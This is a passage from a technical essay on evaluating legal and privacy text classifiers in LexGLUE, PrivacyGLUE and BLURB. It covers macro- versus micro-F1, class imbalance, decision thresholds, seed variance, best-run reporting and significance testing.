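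Some researchers avoid the problem by rebalancing the data. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, turned three of the clause types into separate yes/no questions. They rebalanced the data because always answering "no" would have been about 97% accurate. *Text to Trust* (2025), which compares ways of fine-tuning models to detect unfair terms, uses equal numbers of fair and unfair clauses.

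Balanced data makes accuracy more informative but can make a model look more precise than it would be in use. A detector that finds 90% of unfair clauses and wrongly flags 5% of fair ones would have a precision of 95% on balanced data. On contracts where 11% of the sentences are unfair, its precision would be only 69%, because there are many more fair sentences to flag by mistake.

### Two formulas called macro-F1

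The name "macro-F1" is ambiguous. Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that some researchers average the F1 scores of the classes, as in the formula above, while others average precision and recall over the classes and then compute F1 from the two averages.

The results can be very different. Suppose a test set contains 100 texts of class A and 10 of class B. A model labels 10 of the A texts as A and everything else as B:

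| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/100 = 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Class B | 10/100 = 0.10 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

The mean of the class F1s is 0.18, but the F1 of the mean precision and mean recall is 0.55, even though the model got only 20 of the 110 texts right. The second formula in effect multiplies the precision of each class by the recall of every class, whereas the first multiplies it only by the recall of the same class. The second score is therefore higher because the perfect precision on A combines with the perfect recall on B.

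Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 of the means is never lower than the mean of the F1s. The two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class, and the gap can come arbitrarily close to 50 points on a 100-point scale. The gap is usually much smaller, but in their simulations with moderately unbalanced classes it reached about 2 points, which is more than the 1.7 points of macro-F1 between BERT and Legal-BERT on UNFAIR-ToS.

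The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. In one of their examples, a classifier that starts to favour one class rises from 0.50 to 0.55 by the F1 of the means but falls from 0.49 to 0.48 by the mean of the F1s. They recommend the mean of the F1s because it does not reward lopsided errors, and they ask researchers to at least state which formula they use.

Opitz looked at 42 papers describing recent shared tasks in language processing and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. In one 2023 contest, a team developed its system with one definition of macro-F1 and learned only later that the organisers used a different one.

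### What macro-F1 rewards

People often choose macro-F1 because they want all classes to count equally. Opitz shows that it only partly achieves this. The F1 of a class can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct / (predicted + actual)

where "predicted" is the number of texts to which the model gives the label and "actual" is the number that really have it. To score well on a class, a model must get many of its texts right without using the label much more often than the class occurs. Macro-F1 thus rewards a model for doing well on every class, but also for matching the mix of classes in that particular test set.

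For rare classes, F1 depends heavily on the share of the test set they make up. Suppose a model finds 90% of arbitration clauses and wrongly flags 1% of other sentences. In a test set with 10 arbitration clauses and 1,600 other sentences, it finds 9 clauses and wrongly flags 16 sentences, so its F1 is 18 / (25 + 10), or 51%. With 100 arbitration clauses and the same 1,600 other sentences, it finds 90 clauses and wrongly flags the same 16 sentences, so its F1 is 87%, even though it is no better at recognising the clauses.

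This makes development and test scores harder to compare under a chronological split. If a topic becomes rarer over the years, its F1 is likely to fall even if the model recognises it as well as before. This could explain some of the drop in macro-F1 on SCOTUS and EUR-LEX. Macro recall, the plain average of the classes' recall scores, avoids this problem because each class's recall depends only on the texts that belong to it. Opitz finds that it is the only common metric that strictly treats all classes equally without adjusting the data. He suggests reporting it alongside accuracy, or giving the recall of each class if there are only a few.

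Macro-F1 has one clear advantage over micro-F1 because it limits how well a program can expect to score by guessing. Opitz shows that, on a large dataset with n classes, a program that ignores the text and guesses can't expect a macro-F1 above 1/n, which is about 11 out of 100 for nine classes. Micro-F1 has no such ceiling, because a program that always guesses the most common class gets a score equal to that class's share of the dataset.

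### Texts without a label

The formula for F1 leaves out true negatives, which is a problem in multi-label tasks where some texts have no label. If a model correctly gives such a text no label, the result is a true negative for every class and adds nothing to the score. The text affects the score only if the model wrongly gives it a label. A model that never predicts a label would have an F1 of zero, even if it were right about nine texts out of ten.

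LexGLUE adds an extra class for texts without a label when it computes scores. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain the procedure in *Linear Classifier*, because they had to copy it to compare their results with LexGLUE's. The extra class is not used in training, where an unlabelled text has a target of 0 for every class. During scoring, a text without a true label counts as a member of the extra class, and a text for which the model predicts no label counts as a prediction of it. If the model predicts no label for an unlabelled text, the result is therefore a true positive. Lin and colleagues point out that this is not standard practice in multi-label classification, so a score from ordinary software may not be comparable with LexGLUE's.

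Three of LexGLUE's tasks contain unlabelled texts, which make up 11.3% of the cases in ECtHR A, 1.6% of the cases in ECtHR B and 89.0% of the sentences in UNFAIR-ToS. These shares have little effect on how much the unlabelled texts influence macro-F1, because the extra class for them always counts as much as any other class.

In ECtHR B, the unlabelled cases are those that concern only the rarer articles LexGLUE dropped. If their share is the same in the test set, they make up about 16 of the 1,000 test cases, yet they determine one eleventh of the macro-F1. A model gets credit for them by recognising that a case concerns none of the ten articles the benchmark kept.

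### Always answering "nothing unfair"

How much the extra class contributes to a score on UNFAIR-ToS depends on the share of sentences with no label, which is about 89%. *Text to Trust* counts 8,382 fair sentences among the 9,414 in the dataset, or 89.0%, which agrees with Lin and colleagues. Mao (2025), in *Exploring Selective Retrieval-Augmentation for Long-Tail Legal Text Classification*, gives the share for each set: 88.6% in training, 89.9% in development and 89.3% in test. Weighted by set size, these shares give almost exactly the same total. A figure of 95.5% is also in circulation, but it is too high.

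In the test set, about 1,435 of the 1,607 sentences have no label and 172 have at least one. A program that always outputs "nothing unfair" gets those 1,435 right. Its micro-F1 is about 89, slightly below the share of unlabelled sentences, because it misses more than one label in a few of the others. On the extra "nothing unfair" class, its precision is 89.3% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 94.3. It scores zero on the other eight classes, so its macro-F1 is 94.3 / 9, or 10.5.

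| Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "nothing unfair", if 95.5% had no label | about 95.5 | 10.9 |
| Always "nothing unfair", at the actual 89.3% | about 89 | 10.5 |
| BERT | 95.6 | 81.3 |
| Legal-BERT | 96.0 | 83.0 |

On micro-F1, BERT scores almost 7 points higher than a program that never flags anything, and it avoids about 60% of that program's errors. It would have no lead if 95.5% of the sentences had no label, but the actual share is lower. The differences between real models are still tiny. Legal-BERT leads BERT by 0.4 points, which corresponds to six or seven test sentences.

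The extra class also inflates macro-F1 slightly, because fine-tuned models' F1 on it must be in the high nineties. Without it, BERT's macro-F1 over the eight types of unfair clause would be about 79 instead of 81.3.

An experiment by Mao suggests that most of the remaining errors concern whether a sentence has any label, rather than which one. He fine-tuned RoBERTa on UNFAIR-ToS, then added a similar clause from the training set to the input as a reference. Adding a clause to every sentence barely changed micro-F1, from 95.2 to 95.3, and lowered macro-F1 from 80.7 to 79.0. Adding one only to sentences with a label raised micro-F1 to 98.8 and macro-F1 to 92.4.

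Mao argues that selective retrieval helps with rare classes without adding noise to common ones. But his program used the true labels of the test sentences to decide which ones got a reference clause. The presence of a clause therefore showed that a sentence was unfair, and the model could easily have learned this signal in training. The version that added a clause to every sentence failed, which supports this reading. Mao acknowledges that the setup is unrealistic because nobody has the labels in advance. His scores are therefore not comparable with those of LexGLUE's models, though they do show that RoBERTa makes about three quarters fewer errors with this hint.

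### How few sentences make a point

Macro-F1 is usually lower than micro-F1 because models do worse on rare classes. Mao divided the 100 topics of LEDGAR into three groups by how often they occur in the training set. RoBERTa's average F1 was 90.4 for the frequent topics, 82.7 for the middle group and 75.9 for the rare ones. Macro-F1 reveals this weakness, but it also depends heavily on the few texts in the rare classes.

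UNFAIR-ToS has nine classes, so a change of 9 points in the F1 of one class moves macro-F1 by 1 point. Lippi and colleagues counted the clauses of each type in all 50 contracts. The test set contains a sixth of the unfair sentences, so dividing their counts by six gives a rough estimate of how many clauses of each type it contains. The last column of the table shows how much macro-F1 would rise if a model found one more clause of a given type, assuming it already finds about three quarters of them and raises no false alarms.

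| Type of clause | In all 50 contracts | In the test set (estimate) | Rise in macro-F1 from finding one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 44 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Jurisdiction | 68 | 11 | 0.6 |
| Choice of law | 70 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Contract by using | 117 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Content removal | 118 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Unilateral change | 188 | 31 | 0.2 |
| Unilateral termination | 236 | 39 | 0.2 |
| Limitation of liability | 296 | 49 | 0.1 |

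Identifying six of the seven arbitration clauses instead of five raises the F1 for arbitration from 10/12 (83.3%) to 12/13 (92.3%). That one extra sentence adds a point to macro-F1 but only about 0.06 points to micro-F1. Two more arbitration clauses would be enough to cover the 1.7-point gap between BERT and Legal-BERT.

The test set may well contain more or fewer than seven arbitration clauses. Only 28 of the 50 contracts have any, so the number depends heavily on which contracts ended up in the test set. If there were fewer than seven, each clause would affect the score even more.

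Micro-F1 and macro-F1 can change by very different amounts, as results by Lin and colleagues show. They fine-tuned BERT on UNFAIR-ToS with their software's default settings, first on the training set alone and then on the training and development sets together. The extra data helped on most other tasks, but on UNFAIR-ToS micro-F1 fell from 95.2 to 94.0 and macro-F1 fell from 78.2 to 65.4. Macro-F1 is an average over nine classes here, so a drop of 12.8 points means the classes lost about 115 points of F1 in total. A single class can lose at most 100, so the scores of at least two classes must have fallen. Micro-F1 alone would barely have shown this decline. These scores are averages over five seeds, and single runs vary more.

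### PrivacyQA and PI-Extract

Unbalanced labels have an even larger effect in PrivacyGLUE's PrivacyQA task. Models classify a sentence from a privacy policy as relevant or irrelevant to a question about that policy, and most sentences are irrelevant. All five models that Shankar and colleagues tested have a micro-F1 between 90.0 and 90.2, but their macro-F1 ranges from 53.6 to 55.3.

These scores are enough to estimate how a majority-class guess would do. The best model is PrivBERT, a version of RoBERTa with further pretraining on privacy policies. Its micro-F1 of 90.2 is its accuracy, so it gets 9.8% of the pairs wrong. Its macro-F1 of 55.3 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so those scores add up to 110.6. The F1 for irrelevant sentences has to be about 95, because almost all of PrivBERT's correct answers are in this class, so the F1 for relevant sentences is about 16.

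PrivBERT's F1 of 16, with errors on 9.8% of the pairs, implies that it correctly identifies relevant sentences in only about 0.9% of all pairs. All other relevant pairs are among its errors, so at most 10.7% of pairs are relevant. A program that always answers "irrelevant" would therefore have a micro-F1 of at least 89.3. PrivBERT leads it by at most 0.9 points and may be behind. On macro-F1, the same program would score between 47 and 50, a few points below the models.

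An F1 of 16 for the relevant class also means that PrivBERT either misses most of the relevant sentences or is wrong about most of those it picks out. A micro-F1 of 90 does not show this, even though the task is to find relevant sentences.

Micro-F1 also hides most of the benefit of PrivBERT's extra pretraining. PrivBERT beats BERT by 0.2 points of micro-F1 but by 1.7 points of macro-F1. Shankar and colleagues compared the two models' answers and found that 71% of the pairs only PrivBERT got right were relevant, while 61% of the pairs only BERT got right were irrelevant. PrivBERT does better on the rare relevant pairs but makes some extra errors on the common irrelevant ones, and these nearly cancel out in micro-F1.

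Rare classes are a problem for both micro-F1 and macro-F1 in PI-Extract. The task has four parts, in which the model marks the personal data that a company says it collects, does not collect, shares and does not share. Companies seldom list what they don't do, so each of the two negative parts has fewer than 100 of the about 2,600 examples. Shankar and colleagues compute the scores for each part and then average them, so the negative parts account for half of the result with less than 8% of the examples.

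Micro-F1 is also averaged over the parts, so here it does not limit the influence of rare classes. Micro-F1 and macro-F1 are identical for every model, evidently because each part has only one kind of data to mark and so has no classes to weight differently. PrivBERT leads RoBERTa by 4.0 points on PI-Extract, 66.4 to 62.4, and a 16-point difference on one of the rare parts could produce that lead. The scores also vary more from run to run than on any other PrivacyGLUE task, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to the imbalance between the parts.

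### Tasks where the average decides the winner

On four of LexGLUE's seven tasks, the encoder model with the best micro-F1 does not have the best macro-F1. In two of them, ECtHR A and SCOTUS, Legal-BERT overtakes the micro-F1 winner when the average changes:

| Task | Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A | BERT | 71.2 | 63.6 |
| ECtHR A | Legal-BERT | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| SCOTUS | CaseLaw-BERT | 76.6 | 65.9 |
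| SCOTUS | Legal-BERT | 76.4 | 66.5 |

On ECtHR A, plain BERT has the highest micro-F1 of the seven encoder models, even though it has no legal pretraining. Legal-BERT beats it on macro-F1, which counts rare articles as much as common ones. Both leads are small. On SCOTUS, 0.2 points of micro-F1 equal about three opinions out of 1,400, and 0.6 points of macro-F1 equal a difference of about 8 points on a single issue area.

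The other two tasks are EUR-LEX and LEDGAR. On EUR-LEX, RoBERTa has the best macro-F1 (57.9), while Legal-BERT shares the best micro-F1 (72.1) with DeBERTa, another general encoder model. On LEDGAR, DeBERTa has the best macro-F1 (83.1) and CaseLaw-BERT the best micro-F1 (88.3).

In PrivacyGLUE, PrivBERT comes first on every task by both micro-F1 and macro-F1, but the order of the models behind it sometimes depends on which average is used. In one of the two PolicyIE tasks, where the model marks words and phrases that describe how a company handles data, RoBERTa leads Legal-RoBERTa by 0.9 points of micro-F1 but trails it by 0.7 points of macro-F1.

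Which average is better depends on the use. A publisher sorting all new court opinions by topic cares about the total number of mistakes, so micro-F1 suits it better. Macro-F1 is better for someone searching contracts for an unusual clause, though the score for that class alone would be more useful than either average.

Often nobody can say in advance which use matters. Opitz examined a 2017 contest in which 37 systems classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral, with macro recall as the official metric. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight, and its recall was fairly even across the three classes, between 64% and 70%, whereas the recall of one of the two joint winners ranged from 51% to 88%. Opitz suggests that organisers who can't make a strong case for one metric should report several and accept more than one winner.

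### Decision thresholds

In a multi-label task, a model's scores also depend on the cut-off that turns probabilities into labels. The usual cut-off of 0.5 is rarely best for F1. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate and it gives a class the probability p for some text. F1 is 2 × correct / (predicted + actual), so assigning the label adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises the class's F1 if p is more than half the current F1. For a class with an F1 of 0.6, the cut-off should therefore be around 0.3. A cut-off of 0.5 is right only for a class on which the model is almost perfect. Rare classes usually have a low F1, so a cut-off of 0.5 lowers their scores the most, and it lowers macro-F1 more than micro-F1.

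Lin and colleagues measured the effect with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that gives each word a weight for each class and adds up the weights. They first used its default cut-off, then chose a separate cut-off for each class to maximise macro-F1. They chose these cut-offs by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, testing cut-offs on the rest, and repeating with different parts.

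| Task | Micro-F1, default | Micro-F1, tuned | Macro-F1, default | Macro-F1, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A | 64.0 | 68.6 | 53.1 | 64.9 |
| ECtHR B | 72.8 | 76.1 | 63.9 | 68.7 |
| SCOTUS | 78.1 | 78.9 | 68.9 | 71.5 |
| EUR-LEX | 72.0 | 74.7 | 55.4 | 62.7 |
| LEDGAR | 86.4 | 86.2 | 80.0 | 79.9 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | 94.9 | 95.1 | 75.1 | 79.9 |

Tuning raises the SVM's macro-F1 on ECtHR A by 11.8 points without changing the word weights, which moves it from far behind BERT to slightly ahead of both BERT and Legal-BERT. On EUR-LEX, the tuned SVM beats Legal-BERT by more than 5 points. In SCOTUS and LEDGAR, where every text has one label, tuning shifts the class scores before the program picks the highest, and it helps less or not at all.

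On UNFAIR-ToS, tuning the cut-off adds 4.8 points to macro-F1 but almost nothing to micro-F1, because the extra class makes micro-F1 behave much like accuracy. A model maximises accuracy by flagging a sentence only if it is more likely than not to be unfair, and the default cut-off already does this.

The comparison somewhat favours the SVM over the encoder models, because LexGLUE did not tune the encoders' cut-offs for macro-F1, and Lin and colleagues trained the SVM on the development set as well as the training set. They argue that their method does not carry over easily to neural networks because it trains a separate classifier for each label. But a researcher could fine-tune BERT as usual and then use the development set to choose a cut-off for each label. Those cut-offs would be unreliable for rare labels. The UNFAIR-ToS development set probably contains only about ten arbitration clauses,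 so a cut-off that suits them might not suit the seven or so in the test set.

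## Seeds, training checkpoints and sampling error

Besides cut-offs, researchers use the development set to choose the training checkpoint, and often the seed, behind a reported score. Each LexGLUE test score comes from one of five runs, and five new runs or a different set of test cases would probably give a slightly different score. Many gaps between neighbouring models in the rankings are small enough that either change could produce them.

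### Early stopping

During fine-tuning, the program usually scores the model on the development set after every pass through the training data. Early stopping ends a run when this score stops improving. For PrivacyGLUE, Shankar and colleagues allow up to 20 passes but stop after five in a row without improvement. If the development score peaks after pass 6, training ends after pass 11, and the program would normally restore the checkpoint from pass 6. In LexGLUE, BERT ran for about 8 passes on ECtHR A and about 18 on LEDGAR, judging by the training times that Chalkidis and colleagues report.

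Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found little sign of harm from longer training, although the usual reason for stopping early is the risk of memorisation. They fine-tuned the large version of BERT for 20 passes on RTE, a small GLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another. Development accuracy fluctuated during training but did not decline, even when the model fitted the training examples almost perfectly. If other tasks behave similarly, early stopping mainly saves computing time and selects a checkpoint where accuracy happens to be high.

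Some high scores during training are luck, because a checkpoint can happen to suit the particular texts in the development set. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) compared evaluating the large BERT once at the end of training, after each of three passes through the training data, and ten times per pass. More frequent evaluation led to higher best scores, and the team recommends it. But they measured the gain on the same data they used to choose the checkpoint, so part of it would probably disappear on a test set.

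They also use the term "early stopping" for a different procedure, in which they start many runs with different seeds and abandon the weak ones. For MRPC, a GLUE task about whether two sentences mean the same thing, they found that the best use of the computing time of 20 full runs was to start 41 runs and continue only the best 11 after 30% of the training (41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20). This works because a run that does badly early on usually ends badly too.

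### Why runs with different seeds differ

The seed determines the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the classification layer. It also controls dropout, which switches off a random share of the model's internal values at each training step. Two runs with different seeds therefore adjust the model differently from the first step and end with different weights.

Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the data. That layer contains 0.0006% of the model's parameters, yet its initial weights affected the scores about as much as the data order did. The standard deviation between runs was 6 to 10 points on the three small datasets and 0.3 points on the fourth, which had 67,000 training examples.

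Much of the spread on the small datasets came from failed runs, which did no better than always guessing the most common class. Mosbach and colleagues traced these failures to the start of training, when adjustments to the lower layers became so tiny that they hardly learned. The researchers restored a correction that keeps the first steps small, which the standard BERT recipe had left out, and trained for 20 passes over the data instead of three. On CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the standard deviation over 25 seeds fell from 25.6 to 1.8 and the mean score rose from 45.6 to 62.1. The best run improved only from 64.6 to 65.3, so a team that reported just its best run would hardly have noticed the problem.

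Training for too few steps, rather than on too few examples, seems to have caused most of the instability that researchers had often blamed on small training sets. Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each. Many more runs failed when the model made three passes through the reduced data, but almost none failed when it trained for as many steps as on the full dataset.

Most models in domain benchmarks are the size of the smaller BERT, which Mosbach and colleagues found stable. Scores still vary somewhat, because runs that fit the training data equally well can differ on new texts. In PrivacyGLUE, the standard deviation of macro-F1 over ten seeds is between 0.3 and 2.2 points on most tasks, but between 2.7 and 4.4 on PI-Extract.

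Runs with the same score can also make different predictions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example of two runs that are both 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of the test items, the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy. It also cites a 2022 review by Bethard, who found potential misuse of seeds in more than half of 85 language-processing papers. In 24 of them, the researchers used a single fixed seed.

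### Three reporting rules

LexGLUE, PrivacyGLUE and BLURB each turn several runs into one score in a different way:

| Benchmark | Runs per model and task | Reported test score | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexGLUE | 5 | score of the run with the best development score | only for development scores, over the best 3 runs |
| PrivacyGLUE | 10 | mean of all runs | standard deviation |
| BLURB | 5, or 10 on three small datasets | mean of all runs | none in the main results |

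Chalkidis and colleagues leave out the two worst runs when they report development scores, to exclude failures. This raises the mean and understates how much the runs vary. If scores follow a normal distribution, the mean of the best three of five runs is about 0.55 standard deviations above the mean of all runs, and the spread among those three is smaller than the true spread by about a third or more.

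The team describes the standard deviations as low, at most 0.5 points for micro-F1 and 1 point for macro-F1. But their tables contain larger ones, such as 0.9 for micro-F1 on ECtHR B and 1.8 for macro-F1 on UNFAIR-ToS.

### How much the best run gains

The effect of choosing the best run is easy to estimate if the scores of a model's runs follow a normal distribution. The best of n development scores then lies on average c × s above the mean, where s is the standard deviation between runs and c depends only on n:

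c = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw is below x. The formula averages the possible values x of the highest draw, weighting each by the chance that one draw lands there and the other n − 1 fall below it. The value of c is 1.16 for five runs and 1.54 for ten.

The same run's test score usually benefits less. The expected gain there is

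gain on the test set = c × r × s

where s is now the standard deviation of the test scores and r is the correlation between the runs' development and test scores. If r is 1, the best run on the development set is also the best on the test set, and the whole gain carries over. If r is 0, choosing by development score is no better than choosing at random. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the gains are:

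| Number of runs | Gain on the development set | Gain on the test set, r = 0.3 | Gain on the test set, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.67 | 1.35 |

The best evidence on r comes from Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*. They trained a pre-BERT type of neural network 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, such as finding names in news articles. The rank correlation between development and test scores was between roughly 0 and 0.42. To explain why it can be so low, they imagine two models with true accuracies of 80% and 76%. Chance lowers the first model's development score by 2 points and raises the second's by 2, so both score 78%. Although their development scores are equal, they might then score 81% and 75% on the test set.

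Fine-tuned encoders may behave differently. When some runs fail outright, for instance, they are easy to spot from their development-set scores, and r is high. Base-size models rarely fail, so a low r seems more likely for them.

If a comparison applies the same rule to every model, each gets a similar gain and the differences between them hardly change, though a model whose runs vary more gains more. On PI-Extract, the standard deviation is 2.7 points for BERT and 4.4 for RoBERTa. With the best of ten runs and r = 0.3, BERT would gain about 1.2 points and RoBERTa about 2.0.

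When one model's mean is compared with another model's best run, the gain from selecting the best run does not cancel out. On PI-Extract, RoBERTa's mean is 62.4 and PrivBERT's is 66.4. Choosing the best of ten RoBERTa runs by development score would raise RoBERTa's expected score to about 64.4 at r = 0.3, which halves the gap. Choosing by test score, which is possible when the test labels are public, would raise it to about 69.2, and RoBERTa would appear to beat PrivBERT by almost 3 points.

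*Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (Stammbach, 2026) compares the mean of five runs of the newer ModernBERT with LexGLUE's best-of-five scores. On SCOTUS, the mean is only 0.6 points of macro-F1 lower. If selecting the best run raised LexGLUE's score by a few tenths of a point, that would account for a good part of the gap.

Dodge and colleagues ran BERT 625 times on MRPC, and the best run scored 91.4, above the 90.9 that other researchers had published for the newer RoBERTa and ALBERT. They present this as a warning about comparing published scores. These are development scores, so they include the full gain from selecting the best run.

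Choosing the best run also does little to reduce random variation, because the reported score still comes from a single run. With five runs and r = 0.3, that score varies about 97% as much as the score of a run picked at random, whereas the mean of five runs varies 45% as much. Reimers and Gurevych measured this by comparing a system with an exact copy of itself under different seeds. On English name finding, when each copy was represented by its best run out of 50, their test scores differed by more than 0.67 points in 5% of comparisons. When each was represented by the mean of three runs, 5% of comparisons differed by more than 0.45 points. The mean of three runs varied less than the best of 50 on all seven tasks.

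A practical argument for LexGLUE's rule is that a law firm fine-tuning a model would also use one run, most likely the one with the best development score. For ranking models, though, the mean of the five runs is better, and LexGLUE could have reported it without extra training because those runs already existed.

### Leaders that change between development and test

On six of LexGLUE's seven tasks, the encoder model with the best macro-F1 on the development set is not the one with the best macro-F1 on the test set. The exception is CaseHOLD, where CaseLaw-BERT leads on both. In three of the six, the leaders compare as follows:

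| Task | Model | Development macro-F1 | Test macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A | Legal-BERT | **68.0** | 64.0 |
| ECtHR A | Longformer | 65.5 | **64.7** |
| SCOTUS | CaseLaw-BERT | **74.0** | 65.9 |
| SCOTUS | Legal-BERT | 72.7 | **66.5** |
| UNFAIR-ToS | DeBERTa | **77.1** | 80.3 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | Legal-BERT | 76.9 | **83.0** |

Longformer, a general encoder designed for long documents, trails Legal-BERT by 2.5 macro-F1 points on the ECtHR A development set but leads it by 0.7 on the test set. The micro-F1 rankings change even more. CaseLaw-BERT ranks first of the seven models on the development set and sixth on the test set.

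Such reversals have at least three possible causes. The development score is a mean of three runs while the test score comes from one, so a lucky or unlucky run affects the test score more. Drift may also affect some models more than others. On ECtHR A, each set has only 1,000 cases, and one set may happen to suit a model better than the other.

The published scores are not enough to separate these reasons. For example, BERT and RoBERTa both have a development macro-F1 of 65.4 on ECtHR A, but on the test set BERT scores 63.6 and RoBERTa 59.0. Chalkidis and colleagues did not publish the test scores of all five runs, which would show whether RoBERTa usually scores this low or had one bad run.

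For UNFAIR-ToS, the variation between seeds can at least be estimated. Legal-BERT's best run has a development macro-F1 of 78.2, and its best three runs average 76.9. If scores are normally distributed, these two values should be about 0.61 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is about 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of almost 3 points, which means different seeds could easily produce or reverse Legal-BERT's 1.7-point lead over BERT on the test set.

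### Sampling error

Even a model with fixed weights has an uncertain score, because the test set is a limited sample of the texts it might meet. If a model is right with probability p and the test set contains n independent cases, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 70% on 1,000 cases has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a different set of 1,000 similar cases would usually give a score between about 67% and 73%. On ECtHR A, the micro-F1 scores of all seven encoder models lie within 2 points of each other. Micro-F1 differs from accuracy on this task, but its sampling error is probably similar.

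The formula applies directly to the three LexGLUE tasks in which every text has exactly one right answer:

| Task | Test cases | Best micro-F1 | Standard error | Lead over second place | Lead over BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOTUS | 1,400 | 76.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| CaseHOLD | 3,900 | 75.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| LEDGAR | 10,000 | 88.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

CaseLaw-BERT has the best score on SCOTUS, LEDGAR and CaseHOLD. Its leads over the second-placed model are far smaller than the standard error. On SCOTUS and CaseHOLD, its leads over BERT are more than four times the standard error of the difference, even if the two models' errors were independent. On LEDGAR, its lead over BERT is about one and a half times that standard error, which is too small to be sure of from the published scores alone.

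Running more seeds does not reduce the sampling error, since all runs use the same test cases. BLURB averages ten runs on the question-answering dataset BioASQ, whose test set has only 140 questions. At an accuracy of 80%, a test set of that size gives a standard error of 3.4 points.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful for UNFAIR-ToS. Its 1,607 test sentences probably come from only eight or nine contracts, and sentences from the same contract share wording. If a model handles one company's style badly, it may make the same mistake many times. The true sampling error is therefore probably larger than the formula gives.

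### Paired tests

Two models in a benchmark answer the same test cases, so they can be compared with a paired test. The comparison depends only on the cases that exactly one model gets right, because cases that both get right or both get wrong are no evidence of which is better.

Suppose model A gets 720 of 1,000 cases right and model B gets 700. If exactly one model is right in 60 cases, A must be right in 40 of them and B in 20. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1.4% of the time, so A's lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If exactly one model is right in 300 cases, the split is 160 to 140. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time, so the same lead is not significant. The accuracies are identical in both examples, so readers need the models' individual answers, not just a table of scores,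 to run this test.

For micro-F1 and macro-F1, which are not simple averages over cases, researchers usually use a paired bootstrap. They draw test cases at random, with repeats allowed, to make a new set the same size as the test set, and score both models on it. They repeat this thousands of times. If A's lead disappears in more than a few percent of the new sets, the test set is too small to establish that A is better. For UNFAIR-ToS, they should draw whole contracts instead of sentences.

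A significant result of this kind applies to two trained models, each with its own seed, and does not establish that the released model or training method behind the winner is better. Reimers and Gurevych ran a bootstrap test on pairs of systems that were identical except for their seeds. With a threshold of 5%, a sound method for comparing systems should find a significant difference in about 5% of these pairs. The test found one in 11% to 34% of pairs with single runs, depending on the task, and in 9% to 29% with the best of 50 runs on each side. The test was working correctly, because one trained model often was better than the other. But both models came from the same system, so the next pair of runs could have given the opposite result.

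Reimers and Gurevych recommend comparing the scores of many runs instead. When they did this with 25 runs on each side, about 5% of the identical pairs differed significantly, as expected at the 5% level. They advise organisers of shared tasks to ask for at least six runs per system. One of the tests they suggest, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, cannot reach the 5% level with five pairs of runs, because even if one system wins all five, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%.

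PrivacyGLUE follows this approach. Shankar and colleagues use the Mann–Whitney test, which compares each of PrivBERT's ten scores with each of another model's ten. If the models were equally good, PrivBERT would win about 50 of these 100 comparisons. It has to win at least 77 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. PrivBERT is significantly better than the other models on six of the seven tasks. The exception is Policy-Detection, where models distinguish privacy policies from other web pages. PrivBERT's mean macro-F1 there is 87.3 and RoBERTa's is 86.9, with standard deviations of more than 1 point.

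The Mann–Whitney test accounts for variation between seeds but treats the test set as fixed. It can therefore show that PrivBERT tends to score higher on these test texts, but not that it would on new ones. This matters most when the test set is small. The Policy-Detection dataset has about 1,300 documents, so if 300 of them were in the test set, an accuracy of 93% would have a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

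Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, propose the Multi-Bootstrap, a method that covers both sources of error. In each round, it draws test cases with repeats allowed, as in an ordinary bootstrap, and draws seeds the same way. It then averages each model's scores over the drawn runs and cases and records the difference between the two models. The share of rounds in which the supposedly better model scores lower serves as the p-value, the usual measure of how easily chance could explain a result.

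One experiment compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT. It measured bias by how closely a system's choice of pronouns for people in different occupations followed the actual share of women and men in those jobs. The second method's bias was 0.064 lower on a correlation scale. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, resampling only the test cases gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. Considering only the seeds would therefore have suggested strong evidence of an improvement, which the full calculation does not support.

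### Pretraining seeds

The seeds in LexGLUE, PrivacyGLUE and BLURB affect only fine-tuning. Pretraining is also random, because it starts from random weights and processes its texts in a random order. To study this, Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds and released all the models.

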